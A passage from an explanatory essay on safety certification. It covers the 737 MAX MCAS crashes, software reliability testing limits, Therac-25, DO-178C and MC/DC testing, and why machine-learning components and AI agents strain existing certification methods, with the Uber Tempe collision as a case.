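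Boeing tested the pilots' reaction in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate a cause for the movement. A false angle-of-attack reading also affects other systems that use the same sensor. It sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall, and it brings up alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The simulator tests included none of these effects, and the NTSB did not find them in the stabiliser's safety assessment either.

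On 28 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The crew worked through three checklists, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped them find the cutout switches. They landed safely. The captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts in the maintenance log, but did not mention the stabiliser problem or the crew's use of the cutout switches.

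The same aircraft took off the next day with a different crew and the same fault. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the first officer had to ask air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. After the pilots raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered all but the last few movements before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

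Nine days later, the FAA ordered an expanded version of the stabiliser procedure in the flight manual. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 59 degrees higher than the right one shortly after take-off. This crew discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight data, used them. But the stabiliser was already tilted nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the aircraft level. The electric motor appears from the data to have been on again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS moved the stabiliser once more, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

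Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, pointed to a gap between the reactions assumed in the approval and what real crews did when several alarms sounded at once. This is an unusual common-cause failure. Boeing had relied on the pilot as the second channel, who would act if MCAS went wrong, but the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off several cockpit alarms, which weakened the second channel when it was needed. Boeing's test started from the stabiliser, but an engineer who had started from the sensor and followed all its effects upwards, as in an FMEA, could have found this link.

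Pilots also lacked information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had removed references to MCAS from the pilots' material, and that an alert meant to show when the two sensors gave different readings did not work on many of the aircraft. According to the committee's report, one of Boeing's test pilots described a ten-second MCAS test scenario as "catastrophic".

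### What changed after the crashes

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the approval had complied with the regulations. The House committee's staff replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself was broken. They blamed Boeing's management and weak FAA oversight as well as the engineering. The staff have a strong point about the guidance, which let Boeing assume that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. But the rules already required alerts that pilots could understand even when several appeared together, so a stricter reading of the rules might have exposed the problem.

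The NTSB made seven recommendations. It wanted Boeing and other makers of large aircraft to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assumed that pilots would respond promptly. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions, and to develop displays that would show pilots which action to take first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already noted in 2002 that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a given design.

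Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020, and the FAA issued its revised circular in 2024. A maker who relies on the crew should now verify that the system gives the warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. The maker should also consider what happens if they act late or not at all, and should not use crew action as a substitute for sound design. These are improvements, but the FAA still considers it infeasible to quantify crew error. The analysis may still assume the pilot will act if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive.

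The MAX influenced the 2024 rule on system safety less than the rule's date suggests. In 2010, an advisory group had recommended consistent requirements for hidden failures, and Europe adopted them in January 2020. The FAA expected its version to cost manufacturers little or nothing because they already had to meet the European one.

### What a list can leave out

Approvers can use failure documents to predict only the failures and consequences that the analysts thought of. In the MAX's case, Boeing's analysts had listed the hazard but had not worked out how the cockpit would look and sound when it happened, so they were wrong about its severity.

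Designers add safety margins for conditions that nobody can foresee. They also assume that each part will fail, whatever the cause, which gives some protection against causes they didn't imagine. Because a list of failures doesn't have to include their causes, it may be short even for a complicated system. The FAA gives the example of equipment that warns pilots of sudden changes in the wind ahead. Its software may be very complex, but the agency says that its potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and the loss of the warning.

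A short list of this kind is more likely to be complete, but the approver learns less from each entry. "Misleading information" could mean a wrong reading that lasts a second, or a believable but wrong one that lasts ten minutes while other alarms sound. "Unwanted MCAS movement" was also broad enough to cover every possible cause, which allowed Boeing to test the pilots' response without simulating any of those causes.

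## Judging software, which does not wear out

An engineer drawing a fault tree can look up how often a hydraulic valve sticks, because airlines have replaced thousands of them, but no such figure exists for a new computer program. Valves wear, crack and corrode, and two from the same factory usually fail at different times. A program doesn't change with use, so a wrong answer comes from a mistake its developers made before the aircraft flew, and the program will give that answer again whenever the same circumstances return.

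Engineers call such a mistake a design fault. Every copy of the program contains it, so the usual remedy of adding a second channel does not work. In the earlier example of two flight-control channels, 1% of channel failures had a shared cause, which was already a hundred times too many. If both channels run the same program, close to 100% of the failures caused by programming mistakes will affect both.

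Software failures can still look random. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), trace this to the inputs. A control program may read its sensors 10 to 100 times a second, and it fails when the readings happen to form a combination that its programmers handled incorrectly. A program can therefore have a meaningful failure rate, but that rate depends on where people use the program as well as on its code.

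Engineers who test a bridge with 40 tonnes can conclude that it will hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software testing doesn't allow this inference. A program that handles 20 and 40 correctly may still fail at 30, because software failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much stress. Building the same function in electronics doesn't help much if the function is equally complicated. In some large systems, about a third of the faults were also so rare that each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

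Some designers have tried to make software channels independent by having separate teams write versions of the same program, which then vote on the output. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Using separate versions does reduce failures, but an engineer can't multiply their failure rates to get the rate for the whole system. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, run once a second, and decide by majority vote, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours if their failures were independent, but could fail as often as once in a hundred hours if they were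 not.

### Therac-25

One way to deal with a missing failure rate is to leave software out of the analysis, as Atomic Energy of Canada Limited did in 1983 when it drew a fault tree for its new radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25. According to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation of the machine's accidents, the company excluded programming errors because it had tested the software extensively, and it noted that software does not wear out. The tree included a probability of 1 in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, but no explanation of the figure.

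Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25 gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, killing at least three. One software fault appeared only when an operator corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds. The machine could then fire a very strong electron beam without the metal target that should have been in its path. An older model had a similar software fault, but separate electrical interlocks stopped the beam. The company left those interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

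### How long a clean test must last

If nobody can look up a program's failure rate, the obvious alternative is to measure it. Suppose that a program fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is:

e^(−rt)

A tester who sees no failures wants to rule out a rate as high as *r*. The test has to be long enough that a program with that rate would be unlikely to get through it. If the tester accepts a probability *a* of being fooled in this way, the required time is:

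t = ln(1/a) / r

Such a test supports the rate *r* with a statistical confidence of 1 − *a*. For 95% confidence, *a* is 0.05 and ln(1/*a*) is almost exactly 3, so the test must last about three times the average interval between failures that the tester wants to claim. The aviation target of one failure per billion hours would require a test of 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years.

These figures assume that the program never fails during the test. If it fails once, the required time rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developers then correct the fault, they have a slightly different program, and Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad correction can do unlimited harm. They see no way to gain high confidence in the correction from testing except to run the new version for a long time as well. The test conditions must also resemble real use, since testing the program in smooth cruising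 flight reveals little about how it will handle landing in a storm.

Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this limit. They took a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, and calculated how long testers would wait to see a single failure. Testing one copy would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Flight-control systems are so expensive that manufacturers can rarely afford to test more than ten at once.

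Littlewood and Strigini also examined *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from the failures that testers have found and fixed. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years of testing. They saw diminishing returns at much more modest levels of reliability too. In tests of a command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Testers find the frequent faults early, so each later correction takes longer and improves the program less.

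Systems that act rarely are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, they can cover a century of use in about an hour. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could reach even the flight target for such a program in about 16 months. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testers can't get far ahead of real time. They must also check that each answer is right, which may take longer than running the program.

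Cars have a much easier target, because human drivers kill people far more often than aircraft systems do. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same formula to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the company would have to observe nearly a hundred deaths.

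A large commercial fleet can eventually drive 275 million miles, but only by involving the public in the test, so a regulator can't get this evidence before the cars go on sale. The formula also applies only if the cars stay the same throughout, so a developer who updates the software every few weeks has to argue that miles driven with the old version still count for the new one.

### What earlier evidence can add

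Approvers consider more than test results when judging a program. They may also know that the developer is experienced, the design is simple and earlier products worked well. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge. The approver starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate, called a *prior*, and revises it as test results come in.

Littlewood and Strigini first considered an observer who starts with almost no idea of the rate. After a program has run for *t₀* hours without failing, this observer's probability that it will run for another *t* hours is:

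t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without a failure for as long as it already has. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. An even chance of a billion more hours requires first observing a billion failure-free hours.

They then asked how much an observer would have to believe at the start to reach a strong conclusion from a short test. Suppose the observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the program has an even chance of lasting a million more. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put the chance of surviving a million hours at 46%, and the test raised it only to 50%. Almost all the confidence came from the observer's prior belief, so an approver needs to ask what justified that belief.

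A developer might cite its record with earlier products built by the same methods. If all *n* of them met the target, and the observer has no other information, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, that probability is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. The developer would need almost 10,000 successes to reduce that chance to 1 in 10,000. Even this calculation favors the developer, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are. The developer would also have to show that each earlier product met the target.

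Combining a good record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement. Prior evidence is useful when the target is modest. If the target is several factors of ten beyond what the test can show, prior evidence can't make up the difference unless somebody has grounds for near-certainty before the test begins.

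They advised designing systems that don't need such reliable software. Draft British guidance for nuclear inspectors at the time allowed no one to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a reactor needed other protection as well. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they denied having set a universal numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts then shifted to whether the simulator and the program that checked the answers were correct. The targets had also become harder to meet. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per demand, and a newer design proposed for Britain needed 1 in a billion.

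### Evidence about the work

Aviation authorities kept the one-in-a-billion target for aircraft systems but did not apply it to software errors. The committee that wrote the 1992 software guidelines concluded that no available method could estimate the probability of such errors with enough confidence, so it set no numerical requirement. The authorities instead examine how carefully the developers worked.

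The current guidelines are DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published jointly with its European counterpart. The first version dates from 1982, and the authorities recognised the present one in 2013. The FAA accepts compliance with DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to satisfy its rules on software. The guidelines set objectives, such as checking that the requirements are consistent, and the number that apply depends on the worst thing the software could cause. Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, gives these counts:

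| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

At higher levels, developers must also have more of the work checked by someone independent of the person who did it. The level comes from the functional hazard assessment, so a mistake in that assessment carries over into the software.

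Much of the work is *traceability*, keeping a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, a system requirement might be that the spoilers, wing panels that help press the wheels onto the runway, rise on touchdown. The developers turn this into a software requirement that defines touchdown in terms of sensor readings, then into more detailed requirements for each part of the program, and finally into code. A reviewer checks that the result of each step agrees with the one before it.

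The links must also lead from the code back to the requirements, because a line of code that no requirement explains may make the program do something nobody asked for. Sometimes developers need a new requirement that doesn't come from a higher-level one, such as how long to wait for a slow sensor. They must then send it back to the engineers responsible for aircraft safety, who may see a danger that a programmer would miss.

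Developers also avoid programming techniques that make a program's behaviour hard to bound. Goodloe gives two examples in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. With *dynamic memory allocation*, a program requests memory as it runs, and the memory may run out after many hours. With *recursion*, a routine calls itself, and each call uses more memory until the last one finishes. Conservative coding rules ban both so that engineers can calculate the program's maximum memory use before the flight.

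### Four tests for three conditions

For Level A software, the developers must also meet a demanding standard of testing called *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). Their tests must make every decision in the program come out both ways, and must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose that the spoilers rise if the pilot has armed them and either there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are turning. This decision has three conditions and eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

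| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels turning | Spoilers armed | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, so they show that this condition matters. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for the turning wheels, and tests 1 and 4 for the arming switch. A decision with 20 conditions has over a million combinations, but testers can typically cover it with about 21 tests.

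Level B requires only that the decision come out both ways, which tests 1 and 4 achieve on their own. The extra tests catch mistakes that those two miss. Suppose the programmer reversed the wheel-speed condition, so that the program treats stationary wheels as turning. The program would still pass tests 1 and 4, but in test 2 it would raise the spoilers when they should stay down.

Testers must derive the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that this also forces developers to write requirements almost as detailed as the code, and exposes code that no requirement-based test can reach. A company that replaced MC/DC with another thorough way of testing might lose both benefits without noticing, because the guidelines don't state them.

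### The dispute over process evidence

A catastrophic failure condition (Level A) must be a hundred times rarer than a hazardous one (Level B), yet Level A adds only two objectives and more independent checking. All the objectives concern whether the developers did the work correctly. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it isn't clear how more evidence of correctness leads to a lower rate of failure.

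Critics say nobody has shown that it does. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) found no public evidence of the defect rate that Level A achieves, or of any difference between the levels. DO-178B preceded DO-178C and is largely the same. Daniels cites a 2003 study of military transport software in which analysts used tools that inspect code without running it and found no significant difference between Levels A and B. Littlewood and Strigini wrote more bluntly in 1993 that regulators required a very low failure probability, could not prove it, and so adopted "some other, insufficient method of certification".

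Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, tried to reconstruct the safety argument behind DO-178C for the FAA. Nearly everyone on the committee that wrote the guidelines had accepted that the objectives were needed, but they disagreed about why, especially about why an objective belonged to one level rather than another.

Defenders point to the service record. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service in 2014, and even Daniels, a critic of the missing evidence, knew of no aircraft lost in passenger service because of a software failure. Software had also prevented many accidents: warning systems that depend on it have largely eliminated crashes in which pilots mistakenly fly a working aircraft into the ground, which once accounted for half of all aviation deaths.

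The record is impressive even by the strict standard of the testing formula. If 22,000 jets each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would fly 660 million hours in a decade. A clean record would support a rate of about one loss in 220 million hours for all the software on board. But that rate is an average over many aircraft types and levels, most of which have had years of corrections, while an approver has to judge one new program.

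Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, add that the safety record doesn't show whether the guidelines made the software safe, because careful companies might produce safe software without them. Pilots have also recovered aircraft from software failures. In 2005, a fault in the unit that measures a Boeing 777's motion upset the aircraft near Perth, but the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

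The record also depends on what counts as a software failure. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 touched down lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw, and its wheels skimmed over the water. The software kept the spoilers down for about nine seconds because the wheels carried too little weight and were turning too slowly. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The program did what its requirements specified, much as in test 2 above, so Daniels doesn't count the accident against the software. MCAS likewise did what Boeing had designed it to do when it pushed the nose down in response to a high angle-of-attack reading. Whether the fault is in the code or in its requirements probably matters little to passengers.

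Rushby found that essentially all known failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178C therefore seems good at ensuring that code matches its requirements. Holloway and Graydon emphasise that it relies on a separate safety process to get the requirements right. Tracing and MC/DC testing will not reveal a danger that the requirements overlook.

Defenders also have a theoretical answer to the conundrum. Careful work can't show that a program fails once in a billion hours, but it may show that the program probably has no dangerous faults at all. Rushby, drawing on earlier work by Littlewood, Strigini and others, calls such a program "perfect", meaning that it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. The probability that a program fails on a given demand is then no more than:

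(probability that it is imperfect) × (probability that it fails if it is imperfect)

More careful development reduces the chance that software is imperfect, and testing can limit the chance that it fails if it is. Nuclear engineers usually assume that the software is imperfect and test until the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000. If regulators accepted that good development left only a 1 in 10 chance of imperfection, engineers could support the same overall claim by testing to 1 in 100, which is much cheaper. An approver who is 99.99% sure that a program is perfect can also put the chance of it ever causing an accident at no more than 1 in 10,000, however many hours the fleet flies.

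The first number, the chance of imperfection, is hard to find. Rushby suspects from known incidents that recent aircraft software fails about once in 10 million hours, or more often. If testing of the whole aircraft already accounts for a factor of 1,000, Level A may leave about a 1 in 10,000 chance of imperfection. That seems believable for very careful work. But Rushby worked backwards from the service record to get this figure, so it isn't separate evidence that the process works.

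The dispute matters because companies want to save money by dropping objectives. If nobody knows which parts of the process keep aircraft safe, a company could remove an important one without realising it. Daniels proposed an experiment on existing open-source software. One team would check it to Level D, while a second team would check it to Level C, then do the extra work for Level B and then Level A. The researchers would compare the number of defects found with the effort spent. The experiment could show whether Level A work finds more defects than Level B work, but not whether the finished program fails less than once in a billion hours, because measuring that would take hundreds of thousands of years.

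## Where a learned component breaks the method

An approver who cannot measure how often a program fails can still check it against its requirements. Tracing and coverage testing both depend on those requirements being written down. Many machine-learning components have no written requirements, so several steps of an approval fail.

The American standards body SAE International wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a statement of concerns, with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Their committee asked whether existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems were compatible with the way engineers usually develop machine learning, and outlined what a new standard would need.

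The first steps of an approval still work for a machine with a learned component. A limit on risk applies to any machine, and engineers can still list failure conditions, because a car that doesn't brake for a pedestrian is dangerous whether a written rule or a trained network controls the brakes. Problems begin when engineers try to specify the function as a requirement.

### What defines a pedestrian?

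The software requirement for an aircraft's spoilers defines touchdown in terms of sensor readings. Goodloe calls such a requirement an *actionable specification*, because developers can check a program against it. It has two parts, a condition that holds before the program runs and a condition that must hold afterwards. For example, if the pilot has armed the spoilers and there is weight on the wheels, the spoilers must rise. The requirement also defines an error, which is any other result when the first condition holds.

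A car's camera may deliver two million pixels in each image. To specify a pedestrian detector in the same way, an engineer would have to state which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs and people half hidden behind a van. Nobody knows how to do this, which is the main reason for using machine learning. Developers instead collect images that people have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the numerical settings of a neural network, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Goodloe gives the example of a bird-identification program whose developers may have many gigabytes of photographs but no specification of a hummingbird.

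The training examples therefore have to serve as the specification. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues reviewed 217 papers for *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) and concluded that the specification for a machine-learning system must cover the data and the training process as well as the code. At the time, they knew of no method for certifying such a system.

A set of examples is a poor substitute for a written requirement. The definition of touchdown applies to every landing, including ones nobody has imagined, while a thousand recordings cover only the landings that were recorded. The National Academies committee says that training data will always be an incomplete specification, because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. Developers have to assume that an input between two training examples will get an answer between theirs. People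 also make mistakes when they label the images.

Training can also produce the right answers for the wrong reason. The committee describes a system trained to tell bears from dogs, which treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. In a conventional program, a reviewer who found a line of code that checked for snow would ask which requirement called for it. A network contains no such line for the reviewer to question.

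Some learned components avoid this problem. Engineers already know how to build a conventional system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to turn, so they can state what a learned version should do and check that it does it. Goodloe advises using machine learning in critical systems only where such a specification exists. That would exclude most of the perception tasks engineers want to use it for.

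### Testing all of the code

The spoiler decision needed four tests because each of its three conditions could change the outcome. A neural network's code contains few decisions. It multiplies the inputs by the trained numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this for each layer. A tester could therefore reach nearly full code coverage with almost any single photograph and learn almost nothing about the detector.

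Some researchers instead measure whether the tests activate every neuron, the small unit of calculation in a network. Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful. A handful of images might activate each of 1,000 neurons at least once, but those neurons have 2^1000 combinations of on and off.

Testers usually fall back on measuring an error rate with labelled examples kept out of training. This gives them aggregate predictability, but far less than aviation requires. On ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, an error rate of 5% counts as excellent, according to the National Academies. Standards for critical systems call for failure rates below one in a billion. The committee thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot close this gap.

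The comparison is rough, since the first figure is per photograph and the second is per hour. A car's camera records the same pedestrian in many frames, and an error in one frame won't necessarily hurt anybody. But an engineer can't assume that the errors are independent. If the detector misses a person in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next.

Average accuracy can also hide failures in the most dangerous cases. Training normally reduces the average error, so it tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare inputs for accuracy on common ones. If one image in 10,000 shows a child lying in the road, a network that misses every such child loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. A hazard assessment, however, focuses mainly on the worst outcomes, even when they are rare.

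The measured rate also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Engineers call a difference between test data and data from actual use *distribution shift*. A system trained on scans from a university hospital may do worse at a hospital for military veterans, where the patients have different illnesses. A conventional program's failure rate also depends on where people use it, but its developers have requirements that apply both in testing and in use.

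### Failure modes without broken parts

An engineer who tries to write a failure table for a network soon runs out of parts. The network has millions of numbers, and no single one of them does anything that an engineer could describe. None of them needs to break, either, because the network can miss a pedestrian while every number is exactly as training left it. The engineer has to treat the whole detector as one part. An invented comparison with the hydraulic valve shows what this does to the table:

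| Column | Hydraulic valve | Learned pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Sticks open | Misses a pedestrian |
| Likely causes | Wear, dirt, a bad seal | Some combination of light, clothing, posture and background |
| Estimated rate | From repair records | From test images, if the road resembles them |
| Warning | Brake-pressure light | None, unless another sensor disagrees |
| Second copy | Usually fails at a different time | Makes the same mistake on the same image |

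A designer can still use the table to plan for a missed pedestrian, but its entries give little help in predicting when the failure will happen or how anyone would notice it. Developers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but they have to train that too. The National Academies committee warns that networks learn only the features they need for their task, so they may not distinguish a new kind of object from familiar ones. The detector's success depends on whether the developers' examples of unfamiliar inputs resemble the ones that later occur, and nobody can check this before the system is in use.

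The last row affects the fault tree. Two copies of one network are no more independent than two copies of one program. Two different networks may be more independent, but if they were trained on the same photographs, they may share gaps.

Very small changes to an input can also cause a failure. In one demonstration, researchers slightly altered the pixels of a photograph of a school bus. The two pictures look identical to a person, but AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, labelled the altered one an ostrich. Goodloe gives the property that engineers would like to have instead. If *N*(*x*) is the label that the network gives to input *x*, the network is robust at a particular input *x₀* when, for every *x*:

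‖*x* − *x₀*‖ ≤ δ ⇒ *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x₀*)

The specification requires that no change to the input smaller than δ alters the label. Researchers have studied it heavily because it is one of the few specifications they can act on. It is weak, though, because a network that labels a pedestrian as a lamp post still satisfies it if the label stays the same however the pixels change.

Even robustness is hard to achieve. The National Academies reported in 2025 that the best networks on a standard benchmark labeled little more than 70% of inputs correctly under attack. Researchers can sometimes prove robustness mathematically, but according to the National Academies, these methods are orders of magnitude behind the networks engineers now use for perception. The proofs also cover only small changes in pixel values, not changes to the whole picture such as those caused by fog or snow.

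Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program may handle inputs of 20 and 40 correctly but fail at 30. The warning applies more strongly to a neural network, because with a conventional program a programmer can at least look for a reason why it would treat 30 differently.

### Repeatable but hard to foresee

Engineers can't work out from a neural network's trained numbers what it will do with an image they haven't tried. People often say that neural networks are unsafe because they are random, but a frozen model, one that no longer changes in use, is usually deterministic. Its numbers are fixed, so the same image produces the same label each time.

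Determinism is also less useful here than it is to a test pilot repeating a manoeuvre. A camera never records the same two million pixels twice, and the school bus example shows that a tiny difference can matter. Determinism still lets an investigator reproduce the mistake after an accident by replaying a recorded image.

Large language models, which generate text and increasingly operate other software, are a partial exception. Their operators can turn off the deliberate randomness in word choice, but the same prompt may still produce different answers. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order depends on how busy the servers are. When two words have almost equal scores, that digit can determine which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. Engineers can prevent this variation by fixing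 the order of the calculations, but they would still have to predict the answer.

Components that keep learning in use raise a separate problem. In *Autonomous Systems and Safety* (2017), Winfield argued that learning invalidates a certificate, because the approver assumed that the system would never change. If a thousand aircraft each learn from their own flights, the airlines end up operating a thousand different versions of the one design the authority approved. A reader objected that developers can train a network, freeze it, test it and then release it. Winfield agreed that this solves the problem of learning but pointed out that nobody can see why the frozen network makes its decisions.

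Freezing also has a drawback, because a road system will meet kinds of vehicle that were not in its training data. The National Academies committee wants developers to collect examples of them and retrain the system. Each retraining makes the old test results weaker evidence about the system, as any software correction does.

### The Tempe collision

In March 2018 an Uber test car running the company's own automated driving system killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how much of the failure came from machine learning.

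The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 miles per hour. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. She was walking steadily across the road, but according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path each time its classification changed.

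The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had added "action suppression", which delayed planned braking for one second so that the car would not brake violently after a false alarm, as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes. After that delay, the car could not stop in time. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to soften a crash, and relied on the human operator to take over. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

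Only the unstable labels look like a product of machine learning. Programmers chose to discard the earlier positions, delay the braking and leave emergencies to the operator. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving, and it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras could show whether operators were watching the road, but it rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

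The collision is therefore weak evidence that a learned component can never be safe enough. An ordinary failure table with the line "label changes while the object is moving" could have shown that the system would lose the object's history. But the learned and ordinary faults were connected, because the detector's false alarms had led engineers to delay the brakes, which weakened a protection that would have helped when the detector failed.

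### Giving agents the same task five times

Language models can now work as *agents*, which carry out tasks by using software tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured agents using twelve metrics in four groups, an approach drawn from safety engineering. *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and *robustness* is whether it copes with faulty tools and reworded instructions. *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its success, which is narrower than whether people can foresee what it will do. *Safety* covers how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

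The team released a first version in February 2026 with 14 models, and the final version covers 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, running each task five times. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness where they could, but this was not possible for some models, so part of the variation in those models' results may have come from that randomness.

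For a task on which an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs, the team scores the consistency of the outcome as:

(2*p* − 1)²

Five successes or five failures score 1, and an even split would score 0. Four successes out of five score only 0.36. The first version used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so its published range of 30% to 75% was too low. The corrected results appear in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*:

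| Measure | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability, excluding safety | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Telling its successes from its failures | 0.54 | 0.75 |

An agent would score 0.87 for consistency if its results split four to one on about one task in five and were unanimous on the rest. The last row is more worrying for anyone who wants a warning before a failure, because the most accurate agent scored 0.54, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

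Newer models have not changed these findings much. For the final version, the team added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The team did not test Claude Opus 4.8, and companies have since released stronger models, so the results may not describe the best agents available now.

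Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call the improvement in reliability small, but this depends partly on the scale. The least reliable agent fell 0.31 short of a perfect score and the most reliable fell 0.13 short, less than half as far. In *New Paper*, they admit that a straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect this because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be as hard as the last. In their view, unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

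None of these tasks could kill anyone, so the study doesn't give a failure rate for a dangerous machine. The researchers also say they couldn't calculate a failure rate in the usual way, because the standard formula needs a clear definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and stated operating conditions. An agent on the open web may encounter any page or instruction, and it may reach the right answer in an unsafe way.

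### Drivers and surgeons

Supporters of learned systems point out that nobody can list a human driver's failure modes either. A surgeon's brain has no specification, and examiners don't inspect its neural connections before granting a licence. Some people have proposed licensing learned components in the same way, by testing their skills.

Goodloe considers the idea reasonable but premature, because a licence requires more than passing an examination. Many professions also require a minimum age and years of supervised work, during which mentors remove candidates who can't handle an emergency. Nobody knows exactly what those years contribute, or therefore how to give a machine the equivalent.

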